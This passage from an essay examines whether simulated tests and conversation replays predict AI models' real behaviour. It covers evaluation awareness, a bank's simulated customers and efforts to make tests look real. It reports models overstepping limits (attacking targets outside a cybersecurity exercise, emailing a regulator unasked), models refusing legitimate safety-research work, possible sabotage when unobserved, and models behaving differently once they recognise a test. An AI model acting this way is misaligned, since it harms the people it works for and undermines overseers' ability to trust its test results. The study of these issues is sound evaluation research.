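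The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. With little information, the imitation was poor, and a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers supplied the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. They also had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real sessions. This second check is more useful because a simulated session could look real and still lead the model to act differently.

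Misbehaviour rates in real use are also unstable. The rate for a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions. This suggests using the most recent conversations available. When the team replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Still, about 64% of the time, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, so outsiders without access to a company's records can learn something from public chats.

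### Useful without being lifelike

Nubank, a bank with customers in Brazil, tests its customer-service agent in simulated conversations. A language model plays the customer, and made-up results replace the bank's records. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports clear differences between these conversations and real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations but in only 22% of the simulated ones. Experts who read 100 conversations correctly identified 42 of the 50 real ones and 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

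Even so, four versions of the agent had simulation scores that correlated 0.74 with their scores in real use. This is weak evidence, because with only four versions, unrelated scores would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

Live tests provide better evidence. The bank tried 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one that looked promising but often failed to retrieve information. After the developers worked on that fault, the bank ran a test with real customers, and the share who finished without asking for a human was 8.8 percentage points higher than with the old model. However, the bank live-tested only configurations that had done well in the simulation, so nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have done just as well with customers. Some of the researchers also work for the company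 that makes the simulator.

The bank could still use wordy simulated customers because it mainly needed to rank its options. If long messages make every version look slightly worse, the order stays the same. The flaw would matter if one version handled long messages unusually well, or if the bank wanted to know how many customers would complain. Bean's simulated patients had a more serious flaw, because real people left out symptoms and the simulated patients probably didn't.

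### A system that can notice the test

An AI model may act differently if it recognises that someone is testing it, whereas a lake behaves the same way whether or not anyone is modelling it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It can distort test results in either direction. The model may behave better than usual, or it may act carelessly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

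Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, separate copies of the model read records of its work and judged whether each came from a test. The copies correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. They also classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests. In many of these conversations, people were trying out the model or doing school assignments.

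The second measure was how often the model wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. A monitoring program found such statements in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests, 26.8% in another, and 0.018% of real conversations. The third measure was how often the model engaged in metagaming, which is any reasoning about graders or oversight. Metagaming appeared in 62% and 76% of runs in the same two groups, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

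On the two measures based on reasoning, signs of awareness appeared roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In the simulated conversations, their rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use on all three measures. This is unsurprising, since everything in those conversations except the last reply is real, but it removes one reason to distrust the forecasts.

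The gap was wider in a later simulation of coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which a language model again imitated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between models, because several models produced the original sessions and the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in only 2.8% of its simulated runs.

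OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested could explain why Astra behaved better than Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness. This counts against the idea that Astra did better only because it noticed the test, as long as the models mention in their reasoning any suspicion that they are being tested.

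Every current measure of whether a model notices it is being tested has limits. Asking a model to classify a record shows what it can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. Reading its reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged 746 records. Given one record of a test and one of real use, they would rank the two correctly about 76% to 89% of the time, and each company's newer models did better than its older ones. A further difficulty is that the results depended partly on which model had written the records of real use. All the judges tended to rate those written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

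This difference remained even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages of a conversation. When someone replays one company's conversations with another company's model, the earlier replies are therefore likely to affect how real the result looks.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

Recognising a test matters for validity only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to models that anyone can download and found at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined differs between test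 prompts and real ones, but this difference may not affect what the models do.

Some evaluators already give such results less weight. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for the evaluation.

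That seems right for a test whose main result is that nothing bad happened. A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less in a test of ability, where the model may be trying its best anyway, just as a student who knows he is taking an exam can still show what he has learned.

### The setting and the task

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to find out what lets a model recognise that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company and asked them to help with safety research that they could sabotage. Another language model simulated the users and the tools' responses. The researchers copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, a real coding assistant, to make the setting convincing.

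A model could suspect a test because the setting looks artificial, such as when a tool returns an implausible file. It could also suspect one because of the task, since few real users ask a model to change the values of its own successor. To separate these causes, the team summarised tasks from records of its own staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Three Claude models then compared simulated sessions with real ones. With the tasks held constant, the setting did little to help the models tell the sessions apart. Most did worse than guessing at picking out the simulated session, and the best was right 62% of the time.

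Differences in style between models may have affected this result, because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each judge was given simulated sessions that it had produced itself. Li's team later showed that such differences matter.

When the simulation used the sabotage scenarios instead, all three models could tell them from ordinary work. Their reasoning often mentioned that the situations were unusually sensitive. Imitating the tools better wouldn't prevent this. But Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily make a test invalid. If a model would be just as suspicious when a real user gave it the same task, its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in use.

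Hardly anyone gives models such tasks in real use, so there is little to compare the test with. The team found no sabotage but acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when very confident that nobody would catch it.

The team had a little outside evidence for another result, that two of the models often refused to help with safety research in the simulation. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help with the team's real research, once when the task was only to format text describing the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to confirm a rate, but they show that the refusals were not purely a product of the simulation.

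### Looking real and being representative

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) goes further in making simulated tests look real. Before each move by the simulated user or tool, a program drafts several versions of that move, and a copy of the model under test criticises whatever looks artificial and picks the most convincing version. The researchers also tried running the tested model inside a real coding program instead of an imitation of one.

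They then showed a copy of the tested model one simulated conversation and one real one, and asked which was more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time.

| Tested model | Simulated one chosen before drafting and criticism | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

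Despite the improvement, all four models could still usually tell the difference. Unusual tasks explain only part of this. When the researchers began simulations with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the simulated version less than 20% of the time, even with the better of the two techniques.

Making the tests look more real also changed how the models behaved. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documents showing wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and could not reach anyone responsible. The more realistic tests never combined these circumstances, and GPT-5.5 instead raised concerns with the people it was working for. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused openly harmful requests in the original tests but went along with some harm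 in the more realistic ones, when the harm was part of routine work.

The realistic tests did not necessarily give truer rates than the original ones, because they partly put the models in different situations. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its tests drifted furthest from their instructions. A convincing test that leaves out the fraud can't show a company what a model does when it finds proof of fraud and can't reach anyone.

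A test can thus look real to the model without being representative of use. The clearest example is OpenAI's older test, which uses real conversations that its developers chose because earlier models had misbehaved in them. They are therefore a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave. WildChat's conversations are also real, but they are out of date. A test can also look artificial and still be representative in the respects that matter, as may have been true of Nubank's test with its long-winded customers.

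Evaluators can change one feature of a simulation at a time to find out which respects matter. Souly and colleagues found that the purpose of the research strongly affected how often two of the models refused. Whether the research would change the tested model or another model made no difference to refusals overall. For forecasting refusals, it is therefore more important to get the mix of research purposes right than the mix of models the research would change. Such experiments test the structure of the simulation, but only for the features that evaluators thought to vary.

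### What past conversations leave out

Replaying conversations can show only how a model behaves in the situations they contain. OpenAI writes that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a case. Even if the replay found none, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million, just as 100 failed break-ins don't rule out a success rate of 3%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 30 disasters a day.

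Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely and correcting the estimate afterwards. Suppose all the disasters occur in the 1% of conversations where the model can move money. Replaying a million of those should produce about 10 disasters, and dividing that rate by 100 gives the rate for all conversations. This is correct only if no disasters occur in the other 99%. That is an assumption about what causes them, and the sample can't confirm it because it contains no other conversations.

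New abilities create a further gap. People don't ask a model to run a company's accounts for a month until they think it can, so the records of an older model contain few such requests. In retrospect, the automated audit would have caught one new problem before release, the browser trick that first appeared with GPT-5.1. But this was an easy case because the trick was fairly common in ordinary conversations.

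For rare or new situations, evaluators have to construct the scenario themselves. They have no record of real use to check it against, so they can only argue that it contains the causes that would operate in reality. A fishery modeller is in the same position when forecasting a stock at a size nobody has observed. Parker would call the available tests indirect.

The UK institute's work on Astra shows how hard the results can be to interpret, even when a model misbehaves. After recent incidents, the institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. All the targets were simulated, and that possibility often came up in Astra's reasoning,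 which sometimes cited actual mistakes in the simulation.

If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly judges them to be simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model's belief that it is in a test therefore does not guarantee that its actions are harmless. When OpenAI published these findings, the institute was still running experiments to learn how much that belief affects Astra's behavior.
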